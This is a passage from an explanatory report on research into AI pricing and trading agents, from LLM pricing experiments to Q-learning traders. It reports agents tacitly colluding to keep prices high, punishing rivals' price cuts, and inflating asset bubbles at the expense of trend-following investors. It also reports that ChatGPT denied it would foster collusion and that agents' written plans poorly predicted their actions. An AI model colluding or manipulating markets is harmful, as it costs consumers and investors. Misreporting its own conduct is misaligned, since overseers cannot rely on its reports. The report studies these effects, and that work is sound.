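The agents' written plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the first set of instructions. An LLM's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its notes on insights, and let it choose again.

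Across 3,024 of these trials, the agent's price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the gap between cost and the cartel price. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Deleting the notes could also have changed prices, but it cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that the plans influence the prices, but weaker evidence that concern about price wars explains most of the markup, because the effect is small and fewer than 0.3% of the original sentences mentioned price wars. The researchers answer that agents with the first set of instructions may already be inclined to avoid price wars without saying so, since the inserted sentence raised their prices by only 0.020, compared with 0.058 for the other agents. They also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, though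 firms that maximise their current profit would do this too.

#### Newer models

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI two months earlier, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way to the cartel benchmark. The effect was weaker than with GPT-4, but prices were still well above the competitive level. They also report that a follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

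Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 under the same protocol and saw cartel-like results in two of eight sessions. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.13 on the price index, close to the competitive level. The tendency has therefore persisted across several generations of models, but its strength varies too much to assume that a new model will behave like the last one.

Sellers cannot find out whether a language model would lead them to collude with other sellers simply by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, it said that it would not.

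### Dividing a market between firms

Firms can also avoid competing by selling different products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) with two firms that could both make products A and B. Each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and its price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms made of it. In the main version, the first firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm's costs were reversed.

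Their formulas imply the following results if the firms compete, or if each makes only its cheaper product and behaves as a monopolist.

| Per round | Competing | Dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70 |
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 46.7 units | 60 units |
| Each firm's output of the other product | 26.7 units | 0 |
| Each firm's profit | $1,444 | $1,800 |
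| Consumers' gain from buying (competing = 1) | 1 | 0.67 |

A firm that returned to its rival's market could make an extra $200 in the first round. If the rival then competed in every later round, the formula for cartels gives 0.36 as the lowest discount factor at which the firms would keep to their own markets. The trading cartels discussed earlier needed at least 0.53, so dividing this market is easier to sustain.

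Lin and colleagues gave both firms the same LLM and ran the game for 50 rounds, without telling the agents how many rounds there would be. They tested six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely and consumers gained 0.73 times as much as under competition, close to the 0.67 in the table. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were $49 and $50, although specialising would barely have improved efficiency.

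Many of the models divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers. A firm with a product to itself can still make a lot of it. For example, one Claude agent considered raising its output of a single product to 90–95 units, far above the monopoly level.

Lin and colleagues infer tacit collusion from the fact that firms did not return to a market they had left, although returning would have been profitable in the short run. One GPT-4.1 agent warned in its notes of "sudden retaliation" by the competitor, which supports this to some extent. But the agents may have got the idea of leaving a market from their instructions, according to which making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if it raised profit. They also never saw the competitor's profits, and some may have stayed away because they didn't realise that returning would be profitable.

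### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations there change their prices several times a day, and a public database records every change. No public record shows which stations use the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from the prices. They looked for abrupt, lasting changes in measures such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. If several measures shifted within about four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. Roughly 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

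Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. For example, a station might buy the software because a competitor has just closed, and the closure alone would raise the station's margin, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict whether its stations adopted. A head office that chooses software for hundreds of stations is unlikely to be reacting to conditions around one of them.

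Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and that the effect depended on whether those competitors had also adopted pricing algorithms. In an early version of the study, margins in areas with exactly two stations did not change when one station adopted but rose by 28% when both did, which would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents. In the later version that Harrington (2024) quotes, margins in areas with three stations rose only if all three adopted.

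This pattern makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors and at stations that adopted it when their only rival did not. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, concluded more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

It is still not direct proof of collusion, for several reasons:

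- The researchers inferred which stations used the software and may have misclassified some of them.
- They did not see the programs' instructions or what they had learned, and could not force a station to cut its price to see how its rival would respond.
- Software that matches a price cut within minutes removes most of the gain from cutting, even if a person wrote the matching rule and no program learned anything.
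- Many stations bought their software from the same company, a2i Systems, according to Harrington. Two stations with one supplier might price alike because of how the supplier designed its product, a concern that also arises with rent-setting software.

Drivers pay more in all of these cases, but only some of them involve programs that learned to collude by themselves. The study therefore supports the claim that pricing software can weaken competition when every local rival uses it, but it does not establish how this happens.

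More recent field evidence is broader but less specific about causes. Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026) found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain the faster growth in markups, but so could software that better estimates how much each customer is willing to pay.

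## Can AI traders jointly distort the price of an asset?

Traders on an exchange can move a price only by buying or selling, but together they can still distort it in two opposite ways. Those who know what an asset is worth can trade less than they would in competition, so that the price reflects less of what they know. Or they can trade more, push the price above the asset's value and sell to trend followers.

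Learning programs have done both in simulations, without exchanging messages. It is hard to check whether this happens in real markets because no available data show which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*.

### Why informed traders gain by holding back

In the Kyle market described earlier, the market maker raises the price by λ for each unit of net buying, whether the orders come from informed or random traders. Suppose there are two informed traders, and let v be the difference between the asset's true value and the value the market maker expects before seeing any orders. Random orders average out to zero, so the first trader's expected profit is

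(v − λ(x₁ + x₂)) × x₁.

Given the other trader's order x₂, the first trader's profit is highest when x₁ = (v − λx₂)/(2λ). If both traders choose their orders this way, each orders v/(3λ). A cartel would maximise joint profit by ordering v/(2λ) in total, with each member placing half, or v/(4λ).

If v and the random orders both have a standard deviation of 1, a market maker that expects competition sets λ at 0.471. The table shows what happens when the asset is worth $1 more than expected.

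| | Order per trader | Price rise | Profit per unit | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | $0.667 | $0.333 | $0.236 |
| Both keep to the cartel | 0.53 | $0.500 | $0.500 | $0.265 |
| One breaks ranks | 0.80 (partner: 0.53) | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.298 (partner: $0.199) |

These are also the average profits over all possible values, because v² averages 1. Substituting them into the formula for cartels gives the minimum discount factor of about 0.53 reported earlier.

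With λ fixed, the cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker. People who trade at random lose an average of 0.471 per period whether the two traders compete or collude. Competing traders earn that 0.471 between them, while the cartel earns 0.530, and the market maker loses the difference. A market maker that noticed this would raise λ to 0.5. Each cartel member would then earn 0.25, 6% more than under competition instead of 12%, and everyone else would face a larger price impact.

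### Programs that learned to trade less

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learning programs like those in the Calvano study. Each period has a new asset that expires when the period ends, much like an option on its last day.

They also added investors who ignore news about the asset, selling when the price is above the asset's usual value and buying when it is below. These investors could be pension funds hedging a risk, or amateurs who trade on price charts. In the main version, they sell 500 units of the asset for every unit by which the price exceeds the usual value. The market maker tries to hold little of the asset and to price it accurately, and learns how from the last 10,000 periods.

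Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other program's orders. It chooses from 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. With 10 possible values and 31 possible prices, its table has 46,500 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and ended each session only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

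Profits fell and then rose as random trading increased. When random orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, the two programs scored about 0.75 on the index that runs from the competitive to the cartel benchmark. Each earned about 54 per period, roughly 10% more than under competition. Each also earned about 54 when the standard deviation was 100. The formulas above imply about 49 for competing traders and 55 for a cartel.

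Dou and colleagues report that the programs' profits dipped at middling levels of noise but stayed above the competitive level, whereas Goldstein writes in his later summary that the programs did not collude at those levels.

#### Large price moves as a trigger

When there is little random trading, a program can tell from the last price whether the other program traded heavily. The programs learned to hold back after a modest price move and to trade aggressively after a large one. This resembles the price-trigger strategy that the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. In that strategy, cartel members who cannot see one another's actions compete for a while whenever the price strays too far from where it should be.

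Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order to the random trading after the programs had finished learning. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each made the programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount, and a little of the effect remained one period later. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period, it gained at the other's expense. Both then traded aggressively and earned less. Deleting the last price from the programs' memory eliminated the extra profit. The next section discusses how far such tests prove that punishment sustains the profits.

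The researchers also explain how the programs could arrive at such a strategy:

1. At first the programs choose mostly at random. Against a partner that acts at random, large orders do best on average, so both programs come to prefer them.
2. As random choices become rarer, both programs keep placing large orders. Prices move a long way, profits are poor, and the programs lower their estimates for periods that follow a large price move.
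3. After a modest price move, a large order leads back to those poor periods, so its estimate keeps falling. The estimate for a small order hardly changes, because the programs rarely try one, and eventually it is the higher of the two.
4. Both programs switch to small orders after modest price moves, earn more, and stay with them. After a large price move, they still prefer large orders.

The low-noise market is unusually transparent. The programs' own orders average more than 100 units, while a typical random order is 0.1. Even the 2.5% shock was about 25 times the size of a typical random order, so random trading would almost never set off a punishment by accident. In Tran and Yu's experiment with a pair of language-model traders, random orders were about as large as the traders' own and repeatedly set off punishments by accident.

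#### Giving up on large orders after bad luck

When random trading is heavy, the programs do not react if one of them is forced to trade more. They still earn nearly as much as a cartel would, because they have learned, for a different reason, to avoid large orders.

In the main version of the market, each extra unit bought raises the price by about 0.002, so random orders with a standard deviation of 100 units typically move the price by 0.2. When the asset is worth one unit more than usual, the cartel order is about 125 units and the competitive order about 167. A typical random price move therefore changes the profit by about 25 on the cartel order and 33 on the competitive order.

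Bad luck can push a program's estimate for the large order below its estimate for the small one. The program then stops placing large orders, so it gets no new results that could correct the mistake. If good luck makes the estimate too high, the program keeps placing large orders, and later results correct it. Mistakes that discourage large orders therefore last longer than mistakes that encourage them, and both programs end up trading cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

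Patience, measured by the discount factor, affects only one of these mechanisms. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusive profits when there was little random trading, as the formula for cartels implies, but made almost no difference when there was a lot. In the noisy market, the learning rate matters instead. Programs that give less weight to each new experience are less easily misled by bad luck and collude less.

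In the noisy market, a trader whose partner learns crudely has a strong incentive to use a more accurate program, so competition to build better software might end this kind of collusion. Dou and colleagues argue that it may not, because all the traders earn less once everyone has upgraded. When they let the programs choose their own learning rates, the programs settled on crude learning.

The bad-luck mechanism was also the only one that appeared when few investors ignored news, the version closest to Kyle's original market. Informed traders there must hide among the random orders to make any money, so they can never learn enough from the price to monitor one another. The threshold of 0.53 assumes that traders can see cheating, which they could not do in such a market.

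#### Who loses, and how much

Dou and colleagues report who paid for the programs' profits in three versions of the market with many investors who ignore news.

| Standard deviation of random orders | Each program | Investors who ignore news | Random traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Most of these losses would occur without any collusion, because the programs know the asset's value and the others do not. Two competing traders would earn about 98 between them, and collusion adds about 10, bringing the total to 108.

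The price also becomes less informative. By the same formulas, at a profit index of 0.75, the price moves about 58% of the way from the asset's usual value to its true value, compared with 67% under competition and 50% in a perfect cartel. Liquidity fell too when the programs colluded more.

#### Could this happen outside a simulation?

Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, and in each one an asset had to expire and reveal its value. If a contract expired every minute, day and night, 20 million periods would take 38 years, so a firm would have to train its program in a simulation first. But the pricing programs in the Calvano study lost most of their collusive profit when they competed against programs they had not trained with, and trading programs might too.

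Collusion would be easier if firms used similar software. In the main experiments, both programs had identical settings, which Dou and colleagues consider helpful to collusion but not necessary. They suggest that traders who build on the same underlying models could also end up alike. They also note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Learning programs of some kind are therefore already used in a real market, but this does not mean that they collude.

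### Pushing a price past its value

In a second paper, the same three economists gave the traders the ability to plan, using a method Goldstein calls "coupled Q-learning". He calls the simpler programs "reactive" because they only adjust to the outcomes of past actions. A planning program has extra structure that helps it predict what will happen, including how its own trades will change later conditions. It can make a poor trade now because of the prices it predicts will follow.

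*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) also describes a different market, with three groups: a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs. Positive-feedback investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against prices that look wrong, but constraints keep them from correcting every error.

Speculators in such a market might push a price too far. Suppose, for example, that every 1,000 shares of net buying raise a share's price by $1, and good news has just raised the share's value from $10 to $11.

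| Step | Shares bought or sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI traders buy 750 shares each | +1,500 | $11.50 |
| Trend followers buy 600 shares for each dollar of the rise | +900 | $12.40 |
| The AI traders sell all their shares | −1,500 | $10.90 |

The AI traders pay an average of $10.75 and receive an average of $11.65, for a joint profit of $1,350. If they had bought only until the price reached $11 and kept the shares, they would have made $500. The trend followers pay an average of $11.95 for shares worth $11, so they lose $855. The other $495 of the AI traders' profit comes from whoever takes the other side of all these trades.

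Such a plan is harder to sustain than an ordinary cartel, and Dou identifies two obstacles. The first is that each trader has less reason to follow the plan once a large bubble has formed. At $12.40, either AI trader could gain $281 at its partner's expense by selling its 750 shares just before the partner does, for an average of about $12.03 per share instead of $11.65.

The other obstacle is that punishment is weak when no large bubble forms. If one trader buys too little at the start and the price barely overshoots, there is no large profit for its partner to deny it as punishment.

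The planning programs overcame both obstacles in simulations where trend following was strong. According to Dou, they learned rules based on "compounded" price triggers, without communicating. Goldstein describes a pattern in which the asset's value rises, the programs buy together until the price is well above that value, and then they gradually sell their holdings as the price returns to it. Neither competing traders nor reactive programs behaved this way. The planning programs can also drive the price below the asset's value and then buy back. Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe the end of a bubble as a "crash-like reversal".

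The rising price is enough to attract buyers, so these programs don't have to promote the asset as the organisers of pump-and-dump schemes on Telegram do. The rise also begins with real news, so an observer who saw only the first purchases would struggle to tell them from ordinary trading on good information.

Together, the two papers suggest that whether the price moves too little or too far depends partly on who else is trading. In the collusion paper, the other investors sell when the price is high, so the programs profit by letting the price move too little. Trend followers buy when the price is rising, so moving the price too far becomes profitable.

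Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. That answers one common objection to laboratory experiments, but the programs' strategies still depend on the market in which they learn. Real trend followers might change their behaviour or run out of money after repeated losses, and other traders might learn to sell early. Goldstein's account is good evidence that planning programs can find this strategy, but it's hard to judge how much damage they could do with it because he gives no figures for the size of the overshoot or the programs' profits.

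### Attacks that need more than one trader

In the cartels and bubbles above, each trader can gain by abandoning the others. But traders have a reason to stay together when a trade pays off only if others make it too. An example is an attack on a currency peg, a government's promise to keep its currency at a fixed exchange rate. One speculator selling the currency may achieve nothing, but if enough sell, the government may have to give up the peg, and they all profit.

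In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024), two Q-learning programs play a game of this kind. In each round, each program decides whether to attack the peg, which costs 18. A successful attack pays θ, which represents the pressure on the peg.

- If θ is below 0, every attack fails.
- If θ is between 0 and 100, an attack succeeds only if both programs attack.
- If θ is 100 or more, one attacker is enough.

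The programs cannot send messages. They also do not see what happened in earlier rounds when they choose, so neither can punish the other.

#### When the pressure stays the same

Yang first kept θ constant so that the programs could learn what an attack was worth. In theory, when θ is between 18 and 100, it is stable for both programs to attack or for neither to attack. The programs nearly always ended up attacking when θ was above 36 and rarely attacked when it was below 36.

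An attack earns θ/2 − 18 on average against a partner that attacks half the time, so it breaks even when θ is 36. Each program faces such a partner early in learning, when both choose at random.

People coordinate on attacks less readily than the programs do. Yang compares the programs with human participants in an experiment by Kim and Palfrey (2023), who knew the payoff and both chose to attack only 12% of the time.

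#### When each trader has only a noisy hint

Yang then drew a new θ each round from a distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50, and gave each program a private signal equal to θ plus noise. The programs learned to attack when the signal was above a threshold, so a lower threshold means they attack more readily. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Szkup and Trevino (2020).

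| Standard deviation of the noise | AI threshold | Threshold in theory | Human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 35.9 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.6 | 35.9 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 18.3 | 35.8 |

The programs were more cautious than people when information was good and bolder when it was poor. Yang concludes that AI traders are more likely than people to cause a crisis when uncertainty is high. He suggests that when information is poor, people become pessimistic about whether others will attack, while the programs overestimate how often their partner will.

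The difference in behaviour is moderate. At these thresholds, a program would attack in about 67% of rounds and a person in about 60% when the signals are noisiest. The comparison is imperfect because people saw a continuous signal, while the programs saw a signal with up to 90 levels.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on the learning rate. With the noisiest signals, the programs' threshold was about 27 at a learning rate of 0.01, 37 at 0.05 and 63 at 0.1. The human threshold was 36, so the programs attacked more readily than people only at the lowest of these rates. The experiment shows that learning programs can coordinate an attack without communicating, but not that AI traders in general are more prone to attack than people.

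#### When both traders see the same signal

Giving both programs the same noisy signal, as a public announcement would, made them more cautious when information was poor. Their threshold rose from about 27 to 32 and varied about twice as much between sessions. By contrast, people in an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) attacked more readily when the information was public, and their thresholds varied less.

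Yang also replaced the signal with random numbers unrelated to θ. When both programs saw the same number, they attacked every time, which is profitable on average in this game. Yang interprets this as a vulnerability to market sentiment, but programs that attack whatever the number is are ignoring it. The sessions in which each program saw a different random number provide better evidence of confusion. Some programs in those sessions learned to attack when their number was low and hold back when it was high, although it contained no information about the peg.

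## Do the simulations show real collusion?

A cartel lasts because its members expect to be punished if they undercut its price. High prices or profits alone do not show that anyone would punish a seller for doing so. Suppose two sellers overestimate what customers will pay, and both charge $13 when the competitive price is $10. They score the same on the price index as a cartel that charges $13, but either of them could cut its price and keep the extra customers without being punished.

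To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to make one agent deviate from the group's behavior and watch how the others respond. Calvano and colleagues and Dou and colleagues did this with Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues instead inferred punishment from their LLM agents' written plans and from how prices moved together. Tran and Yu designed a test that also works on LLMs and applied it to the pricing game from the Calvano study and to the Kyle trading market.

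### Forcing one agent to break ranks

Tran and Yu pause a simulated market partway through a run and copy it, including its agents. In the copy, they force one agent to change its price or order for one period. Both versions then continue with the same random events, so later differences between them come from the forced change.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 in the original simulation, and one is forced to charge 1.63 in a copy of it. If its rival matches the cut in the next period, the rival charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, a response of 1 per unit of the cut. A firm that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price, by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut. The researchers therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the forced cut does not raise the profit of the firm that made it.

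LLMs can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers also fixed the random numbers that the models use to pick words. When they ran the model themselves, the rival made identical choices in 94–98% of cases without a forced change. The figure was only 23–45% for a model they accessed through OpenAI's service, which makes those results noisier but does not bias them.

Three other checks help to interpret the results:

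- **Control agents that cannot collude.** Some trade alone, and others have instructions or training that count only the current period's profit. If they reach the same prices or orders, no threat is needed to explain them.
- **Changes of scale.** Multiplying every cost and price by ten leaves the game the same. An agent that understands its market multiplies its own price by ten, so its score on the index stays put. If the score moves, the agent is following a rule about numbers.
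- **Agents told to punish.** The test should catch them, and it did. Qwen3-8B, a small open LLM, had instructions to hold the cartel price and answer a cut with one period at the competitive price. It cut its price by 1.72 per unit of the rival's cut.

### Who punishes a price cut?

The table shows results from the pricing game. The forced cut was 10% for the LLMs and the most profitable one-period cut for the Q-learning programs. Where the researchers trained an LLM several times, the table shows the first run.

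| Agents | Price index | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Small LLM trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No |
| Small LLM trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small LLM trained against a rival that cheats | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

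The Q-learning programs clearly punished a rival's price cut, which supports the Calvano study. But the test covered only one kind of cut, so *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* could still be right that some other deviation is profitable. The programs also lowered their prices after a rival raised its price by 10%. A human cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more, so the programs seem to react to any departure from the usual prices.

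#### Two pairs with the same prices

Tran and Yu trained the small LLM, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. The model samples several prices, and training makes it more likely to choose the ones that earned more than the average of that sample. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50 whatever its rival did, which is close to the competitive markup of 0.47.

One scripted rival repeated the model's last price. When the model cut its price, it won customers for one period before the rival matched the cut, so the model learned to keep its price high. Another rival charged the cartel price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods, and the model learned to match each cut.

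The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, as could happen if two competing shops bought the same one. Whether the model had been trained against the copying rival or the cheater, the pair charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish the two cases. Their responses to a 10% price cut did differ. In the pair trained against the copying rival, the other firm did not respond, and the firm that cut its price gained 39% of a period's competitive profit. These agents had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish. In the pair trained against the cheater, the other firm matched the cut in full, and the firm that made it lost 18% of a period's competitive profit.

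Only four of nine training runs against the cheater ended in this kind of enforcement, two of them narrowly. In three others, prices stayed high but a 10% price cut paid off. In the other two, prices often collapsed to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of runs that end in enforcement could be from 14% to 79%. The enforcement was also weak, because cuts of up to 5% generally paid off and only larger ones lost money.

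The model could have deterred cheating more effectively by answering it with a price well below the competitive level. The cheater would then have stopped cheating for ten periods, and the model would have gained more from this price war than it lost. The model did not learn to do this in any run, because it tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers. When the researchers forced a price war in one answer out of ten, the model learned it in all four runs, but in three of them it mostly used it in situations like those where they had forced it. Untrained models up to 50 times larger tried the price war no more often, so size alone may not change this, though a training method that explores more widely might.

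### Why do AI traders hold back?

Dou and colleagues gave two explanations for programs that trade too little. They attributed it to a price trigger when there is little random trading, and to a bias against large orders after bad luck when there is a lot. Tran and Yu find strong support for the bias but only weak support for the price trigger.

When random orders varied as much as the asset's value, Q-learning programs cut their total orders 86% of the way from the competitive to the cartel level. Yet when one program traded more, its rival did not react, and the one that traded more gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs that ignored the future, and so could not respond to a threat, traded even less.

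Even with no rival, a single program that ignored future profits still ordered about a third less than the most profitable amount. This shortfall disappeared when the program also updated its estimates for orders it had not placed, using the profit each would have earned.

The researchers also recreated the low-noise market, where Dou and colleagues had found the price trigger. Here a forced increase did make the rival trade more aggressively in the next period, by 0.41 units for each unit of the asset's value. Programs that ignored the future showed no such response, which is consistent with the response being punishment. But the response was tiny, since competing traders in this market order about 167 units per unit of value. It was also statistically significant in only three of five sets of runs, and the program that deviated still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit.

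Three differences between the studies might explain why one found a working threat and the other only a faint one:

- **The choice of order sizes.** Dou and colleagues offered 15 sizes, most of them between the cartel and competitive orders. Tran and Yu's 31 sizes ran from large sales to large purchases, in steps of a tenth of the largest competitive order. At most two or three steps separated the cartel order from the competitive one, which left little room for a measured response.
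- **The size of the disturbance.** A program with a price trigger reacts only when the price moves far enough. Tran and Yu forced the order that was most profitable for that period, which may often have been too small. They acknowledge that their test could miss agents that punish only large or persistent cheating.
- **The standard of proof.** Dou and colleagues showed that programs trade aggressively after a disturbance and then earn less. For Tran and Yu, the response must also outweigh the initial gain. A threat can exist without being strong enough to deter anyone.

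Running both tests on the same trained programs would help settle this. Dou and colleagues also found that the extra profit vanished when programs could not remember the last price, and such a weak response does not explain that finding.

### Rules that resemble collusion

Most of the LLMs that were given only instructions reached cartel-like outcomes without responding to their rivals or understanding their market. Among traders that were not instructed to punish, 2 of 140 tests showed a statistically significant response, compared with about three expected by chance.

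Heavier random trading makes each order move the price less, so a trader in a market with twice as much of it should order twice as much. Most LLMs that answered without first reasoning step by step barely adjusted. Qwen3-8B ordered about 0.9 units per unit of value in every two-trader market. If two traders each order b units, and s is the standard deviation of random orders divided by that of the asset's value, their score between the competitive (0) and cartel (1) levels of trading is

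4 × (1 − 1.41 × b/s).

With b = 0.9, this gives about −6 when s is 0.5 and 1.5 when s is 2. The measured scores were −5.1 and 1.4. The same habit therefore looks like fierce competition in the first market and more restraint than a cartel would show in the second.

Pricing agents' behavior also depended on the particular numbers used. Multiplying all costs and prices by ten changed the score in six of seven set-ups with open models. Mistral-7B's score, for example, fell from 0.75 to 0.09.

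GPT-5.2 was the exception. One of its plans was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and it did. The researchers then reran one session from the same point, with the model's goal changed to maximising current profit. Given the same plan, the model lowered its price by only 0.40 for each unit its rival cut, about as much as any firm with that goal would. Its stronger original response therefore depended on future profit, as punishment should. This is the best evidence so far that an LLM can punish without being trained or told to, but it is limited. Average profits over eight sessions were not significantly above the competitive level, and the follow-up tests covered only two sessions, which the researchers picked for their cartel-like prices.

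The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46% of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16% of the open models' responses, but the open models never retaliated. The statistical evidence in the Fish study is also weaker than it looked, because a gpt-oss-20b agent told to consider only current profit followed its rival's previous price about twice as strongly as GPT-4 had.

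### How easily does the effect disappear?

Small changes to a simulation can weaken or remove apparent collusion. Tran and Yu cite *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that LLM agents collude less when they differ from one another. But when Tran and Yu paired two differently trained models, one trained against the cheater and the other against the copying rival, both still charged twice their cost.

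Adding participants can change the collusion score even when no agent changes its behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano, when allowed to reason, traded about half as much as it did alone, whether it had one rival or two. It scored 1.39 with one rival, beyond the cartel level, but 0.64 with two. By the formula for competitive orders, the same behaviour would look almost exactly competitive in a market with five participants. The more capable GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive amount each time.

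A single line in the instructions can also have a large effect. The researchers added "Reference price: 1.34", a price below the competitive level, to the instructions of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Twelve of them then charged exactly 1.34 in at least 90% of periods, instead of twice their cost.

The rules of the market matter as much as the agents. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, put LLMs in a market with four buyers and four sellers and changed only how they traded. Buyers received 84% of the gains from trade when sellers posted prices and buyers chose among them, but only 14% when buyers posted the prices. The sellers who posted prices hardly acted as a cartel, though they had little time to learn to collude in five periods.

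### Do LLM traders reach competitive prices at all?

An index that starts at the competitive benchmark can lead readers to assume that agents would end up there if they did not collude. Human traders often do reach that level. In experiments published in 1962, the economist Vernon Smith ran double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and can accept each other's, as on most stock exchanges. Prices moved close to the competitive level within a few rounds, although each person knew only their own price limit.

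In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 LLM buyers and 11 LLM sellers. The competitive outcome was six trades per round at $2.00. The table shows results from the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |
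| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved towards the competitive outcome as people had. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent instead of accepting an offer, and many profitable trades never happened. In one round they achieved 36% of the possible gains.

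Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices and gradual undercutting are harder to attribute to collusion than economists usually assume. Prices in an LLM market can end up above or below the competitive level because the agents bargain badly. But the experiment had only five rounds, so it does not show where prices would have settled.

### Would the results hold in real markets?

Goldstein trusts such experiments on the grounds that an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is true of Q-learning programs, which take only numbers as input, but their strategies can still depend on features of the laboratory that real markets lack.

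The short list of prices that researchers give the programs limits which punishments they can discover. Tran and Yu trained Q-learning programs against a rival that cheats by cutting its price. When the list extended well below the competitive level, all 50 programs learned to use price wars at least some of the time. With the list from the Calvano study, which has no prices that low, they learned only to match the rival's cuts.

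Training time had a similar effect. The programs that discovered price wars had three million periods to learn. With 300,000 or fewer, only one in 50 programs discovered them. Costs, products and rivals in a real market would probably change many times in that time.

Most of the experiments also have just two firms or traders, and no others can enter the market. Collusion in the Calvano study was weaker with four firms than with two but did not disappear, so the small number of competitors probably exaggerates the risk of collusion rather than creating it.

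Goldstein's argument is least convincing for LLMs, because they read a description of their market. For instance, Tran and Yu's instructions tell traders the only five values the asset can have, information that no real trader would get. A model that recognises an exercise might behave differently when money is at stake. Even if a model doesn't recognise the exercise, incidental details can affect its behaviour. In one run, Qwen3-0.6B learned to use price wars in training sessions of 16 periods, with the period number in its instructions. It later responded to a 20% price cut with a price war in period 3 but not in period 51.

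The simulations are therefore good evidence that learning programs can develop punishment, but much weaker evidence of how often they would in a real market.

### Why the cause matters

Overpricing harms customers whether or not anyone enforces the price, but the remedy depends on the cause. If no rival would punish a price cut, a single seller with better software can profit by charging less, and others may have to follow. Correcting the fault in how the agents learn may also be enough, as it was for the Q-learning traders.

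When agents punish price cuts, a new seller who charges less gains little because the others soon match its price. Making agents more accurate could worsen the problem, because they would notice and respond to cuts more reliably. Changing the agents' goals or how quickly they can respond to one another is more promising. Adding one sentence to GPT-5.2's instructions stopped the punishment, although a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add it.

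## What changes when agents can talk, or one operator runs many?

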